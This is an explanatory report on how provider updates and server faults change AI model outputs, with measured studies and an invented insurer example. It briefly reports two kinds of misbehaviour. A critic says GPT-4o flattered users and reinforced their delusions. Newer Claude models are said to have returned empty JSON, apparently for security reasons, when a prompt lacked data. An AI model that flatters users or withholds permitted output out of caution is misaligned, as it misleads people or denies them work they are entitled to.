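The first bug began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started wrongly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a string of bad answers while others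 had none.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then chooses among the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

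The third bug dated back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token because parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround, which also hid a second fault. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and in some conditions it returned completely wrong results. On 26 August 2025 the engineers released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed the second fault. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It reversed the change, then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

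Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the three bugs, partly because their own tests hadn't detected the drop in quality. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can miss it. The third bug came and went depending on what else the chip was doing and whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Because the bugs affected different models at different rates, users' complaints didn't point to any one cause.

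Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. On 9 September the programmer Willison (2025) quoted an Anthropic notice that described two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), added that one of the bugs had also affected Claude Opus 3.

Pinning a snapshot would not have protected customers from Claude's three infrastructure bugs, but their exposure depended heavily on where they bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two bugs affected neither service. Two hospitals using the same snapshot in the same week could have had noticeably different results if they bought it from different providers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance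 Issues* (2025) reports that outside observers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

At the invented insurer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would affect eight claims a month, about six of them among the 800 that nobody rechecks. Some of those claims would still be decided correctly, and an assessor who happened to see a wrong decision would have little reason to suspect the servers.

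Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders can't verify this, and the company has an obvious interest in saying it, but the post-mortem is believable partly because Anthropic admits so much in it, including that its own tests failed. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use, and it asked users to keep reporting problems, which they can do only if they recognise a bad answer. Anthropic also says it doesn't usually publish this much detail, so nobody outside the providers knows how common such faults are.

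### Why providers change models

Old models take up scarce hardware. A model's weights must be loaded into chip memory before it can answer anything, and Anthropic's models are so large that each copy occupies tens of chips or more, even if the model has few users left. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and Google gave capacity as its reason for restricting Gemini 2.5 to existing users in September. In an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI mentions reliability and a simpler choice of models.

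Each extra model also adds to the work of keeping the service reliable. Anthropic has to check every change to its servers on several types of chip, and the third bug of 2025 affected only some models. With fewer models, its engineers would have had fewer combinations of model and chip to test.

Customers often want the changes, too, because updates can lower prices and fix faults they have reported. Google made Gemini 3.6 Flash cheaper than 3.5 Flash, and made its answers shorter after developers complained about their length.

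Safety can be a reason to retire a model even when its users love it. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw a version of GPT-4o from its API, VentureBeat described a campaign by users to save the model. It also quoted a critic who argued that GPT-4o tended to flatter people and reinforce their delusions, and that the campaign was a sign of this problem. If the critic was right, users' attachment to an old version is poor evidence that it was better.

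Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, people who value that model have to give it up and researchers can no longer study it. It has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day. OpenAI sometimes lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date if they pay for dedicated hardware, though an insurer with 1,000 claims a month would probably find that too expensive.

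## How much do outputs change, and can a better model give worse results?

Since 2023, researchers have measured how updates change a model's answers by giving the old and new versions the same questions and marking both sets of answers. The tasks range from spotting prime numbers to screening online comments. Even updates that raise the average score usually turn some right answers into wrong ones, and an organisation may not notice if the new mistakes are in work that nobody checks.

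### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March version worked through the steps in answers averaging 638 characters, but its June version skipped them and nearly always replied "No", with answers averaging four characters.

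The first edition of the study had used only 500 numbers, all prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this made a change in behaviour look like a loss of capability. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so each version did well on one set and badly on the other. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come from months of expensive training that a provider doesn't repeat, from its behaviour, which the provider can change cheaply and often through fine-tuning. A model may keep a capability that an old prompt no longer brings out.

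Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this revised test. The choice of composite numbers helps reconcile the two results. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which more than half of the composite numbers are even. The March version could probably recognise even numbers as composite, though on harder numbers it sometimes listed the divisors to try without trying them. The revised test also supports part of the objection. The instruction to think step by step added 24 percentage points to GPT-4's accuracy in March and almost nothing in June, so much of the fall came from how the model handled that instruction.

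The revision changed the results more for computer code. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% of the March ones. A programmer who copied out the code by hand would have preferred the June version, but a company whose software ran the answers automatically would have had to repair that software first. Faults like this may explain some of the rework that VentureBeat's respondents reported after changing models.

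A change in the format of a model's replies can also improve results. On a test in which a program used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia, exact matches rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with a later one, partly because the March version's replies were not in the format the program expected.

Some differences between versions are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

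Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4, but they accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users much as a loss of ability would. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that although most metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Monthly records in *ChatLog* (2023) show that ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58% to 48% between March and April that year, while its score for recognising emotions rose in July and had dropped back by September.

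### One update, several prompts

An update can improve results for one customer and worsen them for another who words the prompt differently. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five GPT-3.5 models label comments from news-style websites and discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 59% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. One update lowered accuracy on the website comments by 9.6% when the prompt was a bare instruction, but raised it by 5.1% when the prompt included two examples. Another update raised accuracy on the website comments and lowered it on the programmers' discussions with all four prompts.

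An accuracy score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Only 41 of the 1,000 website comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model in the study. In the programmers' discussions, Ma and colleagues found that 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong concerned toxic discussions, although these made up 42.5% of the set. Those cases would have mattered most to a website that used the model to protect its users.

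These models are old, but prompts still matter with newer ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes tests in which six model families judged whether a document answers a search query. In nearly all the families, updates lost many more right answers with one prompt than with another.

Updates seem especially likely to change behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 against requirements that some prompts stated and others left out. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. The paper's explanation is that newer versions follow written instructions better but have different defaults where there are none. The invented insurer's prompt may never have told the model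 to deduct earlier payments on the same claim, because the first model always did so anyway.

Chishti and colleagues found such a difference in a small, exploratory trial of Claude models. When a prompt left out some necessary data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while three newer models returned empty JSON, apparently for security reasons. A cautious programmer might prefer the empty version, but software that needed the missing fields would fail.

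### Gains and losses in newer models

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. This let them estimate how often each model got each question right. They called a question reliably better or worse only if that share changed by at least 20 percentage points from one model to the next and chance was an unlikely explanation. For example, a question that one model got right 45 times out of 50 and the next only 30 times would count as worse.

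| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
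| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made answers to some questions reliably better and answers to others reliably worse, regardless of how the average changed. To check that their rule for detecting these changes wasn't picking up noise, Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times. The rule then found almost no changes.

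Formatting still accounts for some of the losses. The instruction-following test has a strict marking scheme and a looser one that overlooks layout details. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below under loose marking. Sol's answers apparently followed the instructions but were formatted slightly differently. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the size of the loss depends on what the customer does with the answer.

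Xu and Wu's percentages probably overstate how much routine work would change. They chose tests on which the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, and rejected several popular ones that the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. Claims that any model can easily sort would produce fewer changes. They also kept the prompts fixed, whereas a customer might recover some of the losses by adapting its prompt to the new version.

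Many outputs are matters of degree, and an update can shift all of them at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares how AI models graded school-style essays before and after five version changes. All five changed how strictly the models marked, but some made marking stricter and others more lenient, even among one company's models. At the insurer, a new version might value water damage slightly lower than the old one did. Customers would then receive less, but an assessor could find each payment defensible, and a test that marks decisions only as right or wrong might miss the change.

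Outputs have also reportedly drifted under names that should refer to a fixed model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers repeated their June tests in August, using the most specific model name the provider offered. One measure had halved, while a related one hadn't changed. The model also reasoned before every answer, up from 59% of the time in June. The researchers suspected a change in the systems around the model.

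Other evidence of such drift is thinner. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as a grader. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. A silent update might have caused this, but so might a change to the provider's servers or an undetected fault in the researchers' own software, so they go too far in saying that an update is the only plausible explanation. A clearer case involves an alias. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

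### Negative flips

A negative flip is a single case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate, or NFR, as the share of all cases that are negative flips:

NFR = (1/N) × the number of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong

Here N is the number of cases in the test. The positive flip rate, PFR, is the same calculation for cases that went from wrong to right. The old version's right answers consist of the cases both versions got right plus the negative flips. The new version's consist of the cases both got right plus the positive flips. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases they share:

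accuracy gain = PFR − NFR

Suppose a new version of the insurer's model raises accuracy by three percentage points, or 30 claims in 1,000. The same gain could come from correcting 30 decisions and introducing no new errors, or from correcting 130 and introducing 100 new errors. In the second case, 100 customers a month would get a wrong decision on a claim that the old version would have handled correctly.

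Chen and colleagues' results on the US medical licensing exam show that many answers can change even when accuracy changes little. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, a drop of 4.2 points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. The formula gives an NFR of at least 4.2%, and it can be at most 8.2% because negative and positive flips together can't exceed the share of answers that changed. At 8.2%, the June version would have corrected about half as many answers as it newly got wrong.

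Flips can occur even when nobody has tried to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition models that had the same design and training data but started training from different random numbers. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they gave different results on 10.4% of the images, which implies an NFR of about 5.2%. Training adjusts a model's weights to make few mistakes on average, and many sets of weights do this about equally well while failing on different images. Flips can also occur when the new model is much better. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early model, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, they measured an NFR of 3%.

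Language models follow the same pattern. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models adapted to the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a passage, accuracy barely changed between Llama 1 (72.74%) and Llama 2 (72.91%). But the NFR was 10.27%, so about a fifth of the answers had switched between right and wrong. On the same test, updating Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by eight points, with an NFR of 3.09%. The paper generally found more negative flips when the gain in accuracy was smaller. An update that a provider describes as a minor improvement may therefore need as much checking as one it describes as a breakthrough.

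A low NFR can be misleading if the old version was poor. Phi 1 solved 3.41% of a set of school mathematics problems, and Phi 1.5 solved 30.02%. The NFR was 2.01%, but Phi 1.5 failed on about 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right, instead of by all cases. The resulting figure is more useful to people who rely on those right answers, but it shouldn't be compared directly with an NFR calculated by Yan's method.

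For open-ended writing, the number of flips depends on how finely the outputs are scored. Echterhoff and colleagues scored summaries of conversations by how many words they shared with a reference summary. The average score hardly changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but 49% of the summaries scored lower with Llama 2. Many of those probably differed by a word or two that no reader would mind.

Flips would be easier for an organisation to handle if it could predict them, but many occur where the old model seemed sure of its answer. When Ma and colleagues asked each question 20 times, 64% of the flips to a wrong answer were on questions the model had answered the same way every time. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips across five updates to small open-weight models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities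 more often helped with code and harder mathematics.

Some of the flips Sheng and Lu illustrate are simple mistakes. One problem asks how much a teacher earns from five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. The old model answered correctly, but the new one apparently counted only one weekday. Most of their measures need numbers from inside the model, which customers of hosted models usually don't get.

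Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained new image models to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old model had got right. This cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely reduced accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method to cut the NFR of language models by up to 40%. Negative flips are harder to prevent when an update adds new categories, because categories that the model used to separate easily move closer together. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) found NFRs of 14% and 9% on two sets of images without mitigation, and reduced them to about 9% and 6%. All these methods require access to the model's weights, so an insurer that rents its model benefits only if the provider uses them.

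### When staff know the old model's weaknesses

People who work with a model learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless or harmful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to start doubting its predictions for them, so she may make wrong decisions where the old version would have advised her correctly.

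Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. A developer can't find out what every user believes, so Bansal and colleagues also propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. This score equals one minus the flip rate that Sheng and Lu use.

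They tested the idea with a game for online workers. Each player decided whether 150 objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had assigned the right answers at random, but they could learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also pay for a perfect calculation, which left them with nothing for that object. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning when to distrust it.

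Halfway through the game, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the updated Marvin's mistakes stayed within the old pattern, perhaps on small blue squares only, and the players' results improved. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than they would have done without the update, because they had to learn the new pattern. The payments help to explain this. A player who knew Marvin's weaknesses perfectly could expect to earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents afterwards. Wrongly accepting one of Marvin's answers cost 16 cents, as much as the update added over 80 objects.

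The game probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because an experienced claims assessor can often see for herself that a decision is wrong. But the players also learned the result after every object, which helped them adjust. An insurer may not hear about a wrong payment for months, if ever.

Bansal and colleagues then looked for incompatible updates in real data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained simple prediction programs on 200 records and replacements on 5,000. Every replacement was better, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the replacement failed on 60% of the cases that the first program had got right. Going from 200 records to 5,000 is a drastic update, so customers of a mature language model would probably see higher scores.

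### The insurer's better model

The invented insurer also relies on knowing where its model goes wrong. Its assessors recheck 200 unusual claims a month because they once found that the mistakes fell there, and they leave the other 800 alone. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors a month and the new version makes 70, distributed like this:

| | Errors in 200 unusual claims (all rechecked) | Errors in 800 ordinary claims (none rechecked) | All errors | Accuracy |
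|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 100 | 90% |
| New version | 20 | 50 | 70 | 93% |

If the assessors catch every error in the decisions they recheck, they correct 80 of the old version's mistakes each month and 20 reach customers. They correct only 20 of the new version's mistakes, so 50 reach customers each month, even though the new version is more accurate.

The assessors would see the opposite, because the share of wrong decisions in the claims they read has fallen from 40% to 10%. They would probably tell their managers that the new version is a great improvement, and they would be right about those claims. The provider's statement that the new version is more accurate would also be true.

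The new version makes 30 more errors on ordinary claims than the old one did, so at least 30 of its errors must be negative flips, an NFR of at least 3%. The NFR would be 7% if the old version had been right on all 70 claims that the new one gets wrong. The insurer couldn't tell from the totals in the table where the NFR falls between these two figures.

The example assumes that the mix of claims stays the same, that assessors go on checking the same kinds of claim, and that they catch every mistake in those claims. The last assumption is optimistic, but the new version would let more errors through as long as assessors caught more than half of those mistakes. If they caught 90%, 28 errors would get through with the old version and 52 with the new one. If they caught half, 60 would get through with either version. Below that, the new version would be better for customers as well, because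 assessors would correct too few of the old version's mistakes to make up for its lower accuracy.

An error count also doesn't measure the size of the errors or the time assessors spend correcting them. With the new version, assessors have 60 fewer decisions to correct each month, and the insurer could use the hours saved to look at ordinary claims.

A less accurate version can also let fewer errors reach customers. A version with 110 errors, 100 of them in unusual claims, would be 89% accurate, which is worse than the old version, but only 10 of its errors would reach customers. All these numbers are invented, and no study cited here measured such a reversal at a real insurer. The studies do show that an update can improve average performance while adding mistakes in particular kinds of case, which is the main condition for a reversal.

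Retraining the assessors could remove the loss if the new mistakes follow a pattern that people can learn. Suppose all 50 errors in ordinary claims fall among 150 claims for slow leaks, where the new version confuses gradual damage with a burst pipe. Once the assessors know this, they can recheck those 150 claims and use their remaining 50 checks on unusual ones. If the errors in unusual claims are evenly spread, they will catch another five errors. With the same number of checks, 15 errors would then get through, compared with 20 under the old version.

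If the 50 errors are scattered evenly across the 800 ordinary claims, retraining won't help, because the assessors would already be checking the claims most likely to be wrong. About 6% of ordinary claims would be wrong, compared with 10% of unusual ones. To get uncaught errors back down to 20, the assessors would have to recheck 480 ordinary claims as well as the 200 unusual ones, more than three times their present work.

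Bansal and colleagues warn that retraining people may be impractical when updates come often, or when a new version changes in too many ways to summarise usefully. The insurer would have to find the problem before it could retrain anyone. Its assessors can't learn that the new version mishandles slow leaks until somebody reads a batch of ordinary claims, and nobody does that under the present division of work.

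## How can an organisation test whether a new version is better?

An organisation can compare two versions of a model by giving both the same real cases and checking their answers against ones it knows are right, but a careless test can easily favour the worse version.

### Building a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of real cases with agreed correct answers. Public test collections are larger and free, but their questions may have little in common with an organisation's own work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month, but Verint's own test set had only 51 questions because the company had few people to mark answers. The team added 200 questions from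 each of two public collections. It later dropped one collection because the models gave too few wrong answers to show whether the automatic marking could recognise errors.

Three assessors marked a sample of 146 answers together, without seeing the automatic marks, and wrote guidelines for borderline cases as they went. Verint counted answers of "I don't know" separately instead of marking them wrong, because it prefers them to confident mistakes. The insurer would need a similar rule for claims that the model refers to an assessor.

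The insurer's cheapest reference set would contain only unusual claims, because assessors have already decided those, but it would not show how the system handles ordinary ones. The insurer could instead pick 500 old claims at random, with 100 unusual and 400 ordinary to match the proportions of the two groups, and have its assessors decide every one afresh. The result would still depend heavily on who chooses the cases and settles the answers.

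The team at Verint also tested one of the candidate models with five rewritten prompts, some written by hand and some by software. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both sets of questions. Other updates have affected prompts very differently, so it makes sense to test the new version with the old prompt first and rewrite the prompt only if the new version does badly.

### Running both versions several times

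A model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next without any update. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small open-weight models, 2,000 exam questions ten times each, then checked what a tester would have concluded from a single run of each model. The ten runs showed a reliable change on 425 questions, and the single runs missed 179 (42%) of these. The single runs also showed changes on 329 questions, of which 83 (25%) had not reliably changed.

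Xu and Wu found much the same with newer OpenAI models. When they picked one of their 50 runs at random from each model, the answer went from right to wrong in 175 comparisons, but the new model was reliably worse in only 87 of them. In another 105 comparisons, the new model was reliably worse but the single runs showed no change.

Chance flips between right and wrong answers go in both directions, so one run of each version can still show which is right more often across hundreds of cases. One run of each is much less useful for identifying which cases got worse, which an organisation needs to know to repair a prompt or warn its staff. For small models answering multiple-choice questions, Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means that repeating the exercise would rank the questions identically. Chishti and colleagues used three to five runs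 and regard the right number as an open problem.

The insurer could run each version three times on each claim and count the majority decision. It should also record how often the three runs disagree, because in daily use it will run the model only once per claim.

### Comparing the versions case by case

Suppose the insurer gets these results:

| | Claims | Old version right | New version right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
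|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 100 | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 400 | 390 | 375 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 500 | 450 | 465 | 30 | 15 |

The new version is right on 93% of claims and the old one on 90%. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a gap like this, using only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 cases, in which a new method gets eight right that the old one got wrong, and one wrong that the old one got right. The test ignores the other 11, where both methods were right or both were wrong. If the two methods were equally good, each of the nine remaining cases would be equally likely to favour either one.

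With enough flips, the test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by their total:

(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, meaning that if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 40. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses a slightly stricter formula for 25 or more flips, which would give about 0.04. Under either formula, the evidence favours the new version.

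Testing both versions on the same claims makes the comparison more sensitive. If the insurer had used a different set of 500 claims for each version and got the same totals, the p-value would have been about 0.09, because one set might have been easier.

On the ordinary claims alone, the result is the opposite. All 15 flips went from right to wrong. With so few flips, the insurer should calculate the probability exactly, as for 15 coin tosses that all land the same way:

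p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006

The new version is better overall but worse on ordinary claims, and the evidence for the decline is much stronger. Nobody rechecks ordinary claims, so all 15 new errors would reach customers.

Ma and colleagues recommend comparing versions on groups of similar cases, because an overall average doesn't show where a new version got worse. In their study, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong in an update, too many for a team to investigate one by one. Cacioli's results also show how an overall score can hide losses. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it got reliably worse on more physics questions than it got better on.

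An organisation should choose the groups before it sees the results. If the insurer divided its claims into 20 types, it could expect one to show a "significant" change at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. The result for ordinary claims would easily pass this stricter test.

Errors also differ in their consequences. Suppose an assessor takes half an hour to correct a decision on an unusual claim, and a wrong decision on an ordinary claim overpays or underpays a customer by £400. In the 500 test claims, the new version would save assessors 15 hours of corrections but add £6,000 of wrong payments. The insurer cannot use a statistical test to decide whether that is a good exchange.

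### How many cases does a test need?

Small differences are expensive to detect. For a paired comparison, the number of cases is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of cases that flip) / (difference in accuracy)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test finds a difference one time in 20 when none exists, and detects a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. In the insurer's test, 9% of claims flipped. To detect a difference of one percentage point at that rate, the insurer would need 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.01², or about 7,060 claims. Deciding them at ten minutes each would take its assessors about 1,180 hours, or 31 weeks' work for one person. The insurer receives only 1,000 claims a month, and its provider may retire the old version after 60 days' notice.

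The formula squares the difference, so detecting a difference three times as large takes only a ninth as many cases. The insurer would need about 780 claims, or 130 hours, to detect a three-point difference. With the 500 it used, it would detect a real three-point gain only about 60% of the time.

A test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. Casey and colleagues used a more cautious rule and rejected any model that could plausibly be worse than the old one. One candidate, Gemma 3 27B, scored slightly better than the old model on Verint's own questions, but the plausible range ran from 4.8 points worse to 6.0 points better, so the team dropped it.

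Assessors could run the large test in less time by reading only the claims on which the two versions' decisions or awards differ. If both the decision and the sum match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the claim can't be a flip. With 9% of 7,060 claims flipping, assessors would read about 635 claims, which would take 106 hours, plus any that the two versions got wrong in different ways. Assessors shouldn't know which version made which decision.

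This shortcut doesn't show how often both versions make the same mistake. It also doesn't work for letters or reports, since two versions almost never write identical text.

### Contracts and gates

Someone then has to decide whether the new version is good enough to use. Chishti and colleagues propose that organisations set the criteria in advance in "production contracts". These are an organisation's own written requirements for the model's output, not agreements with the provider, and each has a measurable threshold. The organisation sorts its test cases into categories of risk, and a "compatibility gate" blocks the new version if any category falls below its threshold.

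One example is a system that writes code. More than 95% of its database programs must pass their tests, all of its JSON must follow the required format, and none of its code may contain a security violation. If the new version fails, the team can change the prompt, change how it uses the model or switch to a fallback, then test again.

The insurer's new version would pass a test that required 90% accuracy overall. It would fail if the test also required 97% accuracy on ordinary claims, because accuracy on those claims has fallen from 97.5% to 93.75%.

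Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Chance makes any threshold unreliable when there are few test cases. Suppose a gate requires a version to pass more than 95 of 100 cases. A version with a true pass rate of 96% would fail the gate about 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 94% would pass it about 28% of the time. If 100 tests find no security violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%.

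Even so, a rough threshold set beforehand is better than one set afterwards. *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells such advice, warns against basing the criteria on the new model's output. A manager who has already announced the switch will be tempted to do this.

A gate can delay only those changes that the organisation controls. It can't postpone the old version's retirement, and a silent update reaches customers before the organisation has tested it.

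### Running the new version beside the old

Next month's claims may not resemble old ones, so once a new version passes the test on old claims, the organisation should also test it on live ones before anyone relies on it. In shadow testing, software sends a copy of each request to the new version while customers still get the old version's answers. IntuitionLabs notes that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services offer tools for this.

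The insurer would pay to process each claim twice, which at £2 a claim adds £2,000 a month. If the versions performed on live claims as they did on the test set, they would disagree on about 60 unusual claims and 30 ordinary ones. Assessors already recheck the unusual ones. Reading the 30 ordinary claims would take them another five hours and would show that the new version was wrong on all of them. Chance variation between runs would add some disagreements, but this is still a cheap way to look for errors in ordinary claims, which nobody currently checks.

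Shadow testing works better for a model that recommends decisions than for one that carries them out. If the insurer's model paid customers directly, the programmers would have to stop the shadow copy from paying them a second time. The test also can't show how staff or customers would respond to the new answers, because neither group sees them. To learn that, the insurer could move a small share of claims to the new version and increase the share gradually.

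The organisation also needs a way to return to the old version. IntuitionLabs recommends writing down, before the switch, the exact name of the old snapshot, how long it will remain available, what would trigger a return to it and who can order one. The retirement date matters most. An insurer that spends 50 of its 60 days' notice on testing has only ten days left in which it can go back, and ten days of complaints may not reveal much.

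### Detecting that a model has changed

These steps depend on the organisation knowing that an update is coming. Researchers have developed tests that detect unannounced updates without needing correct answers to compare against.

In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues had OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features of each text, such as its length, its emotional tone and how well an older model could predict its words. They then compared batches with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of the insurer's letters in January were shorter than 200 words, compared with 55% in February. That gap is 15 percentage points, and with 500 letters in each batch, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than nine points.

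With the predictability measure, the test distinguished the two models in each of the four pairs that Dima and colleagues compared, and it raised no false alarm when they compared a model with itself. In batches of 22,000 texts, it could detect when a different model had written an extra 4% or 5% of the texts, but not an extra 1%.

Newer methods need far less text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that takes a few hundred requests, costs cents, and can detect when a provider answers 10% of requests with a different model. Avoiding false alarms is much of the difficulty, because honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways.

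*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in models served by seven providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

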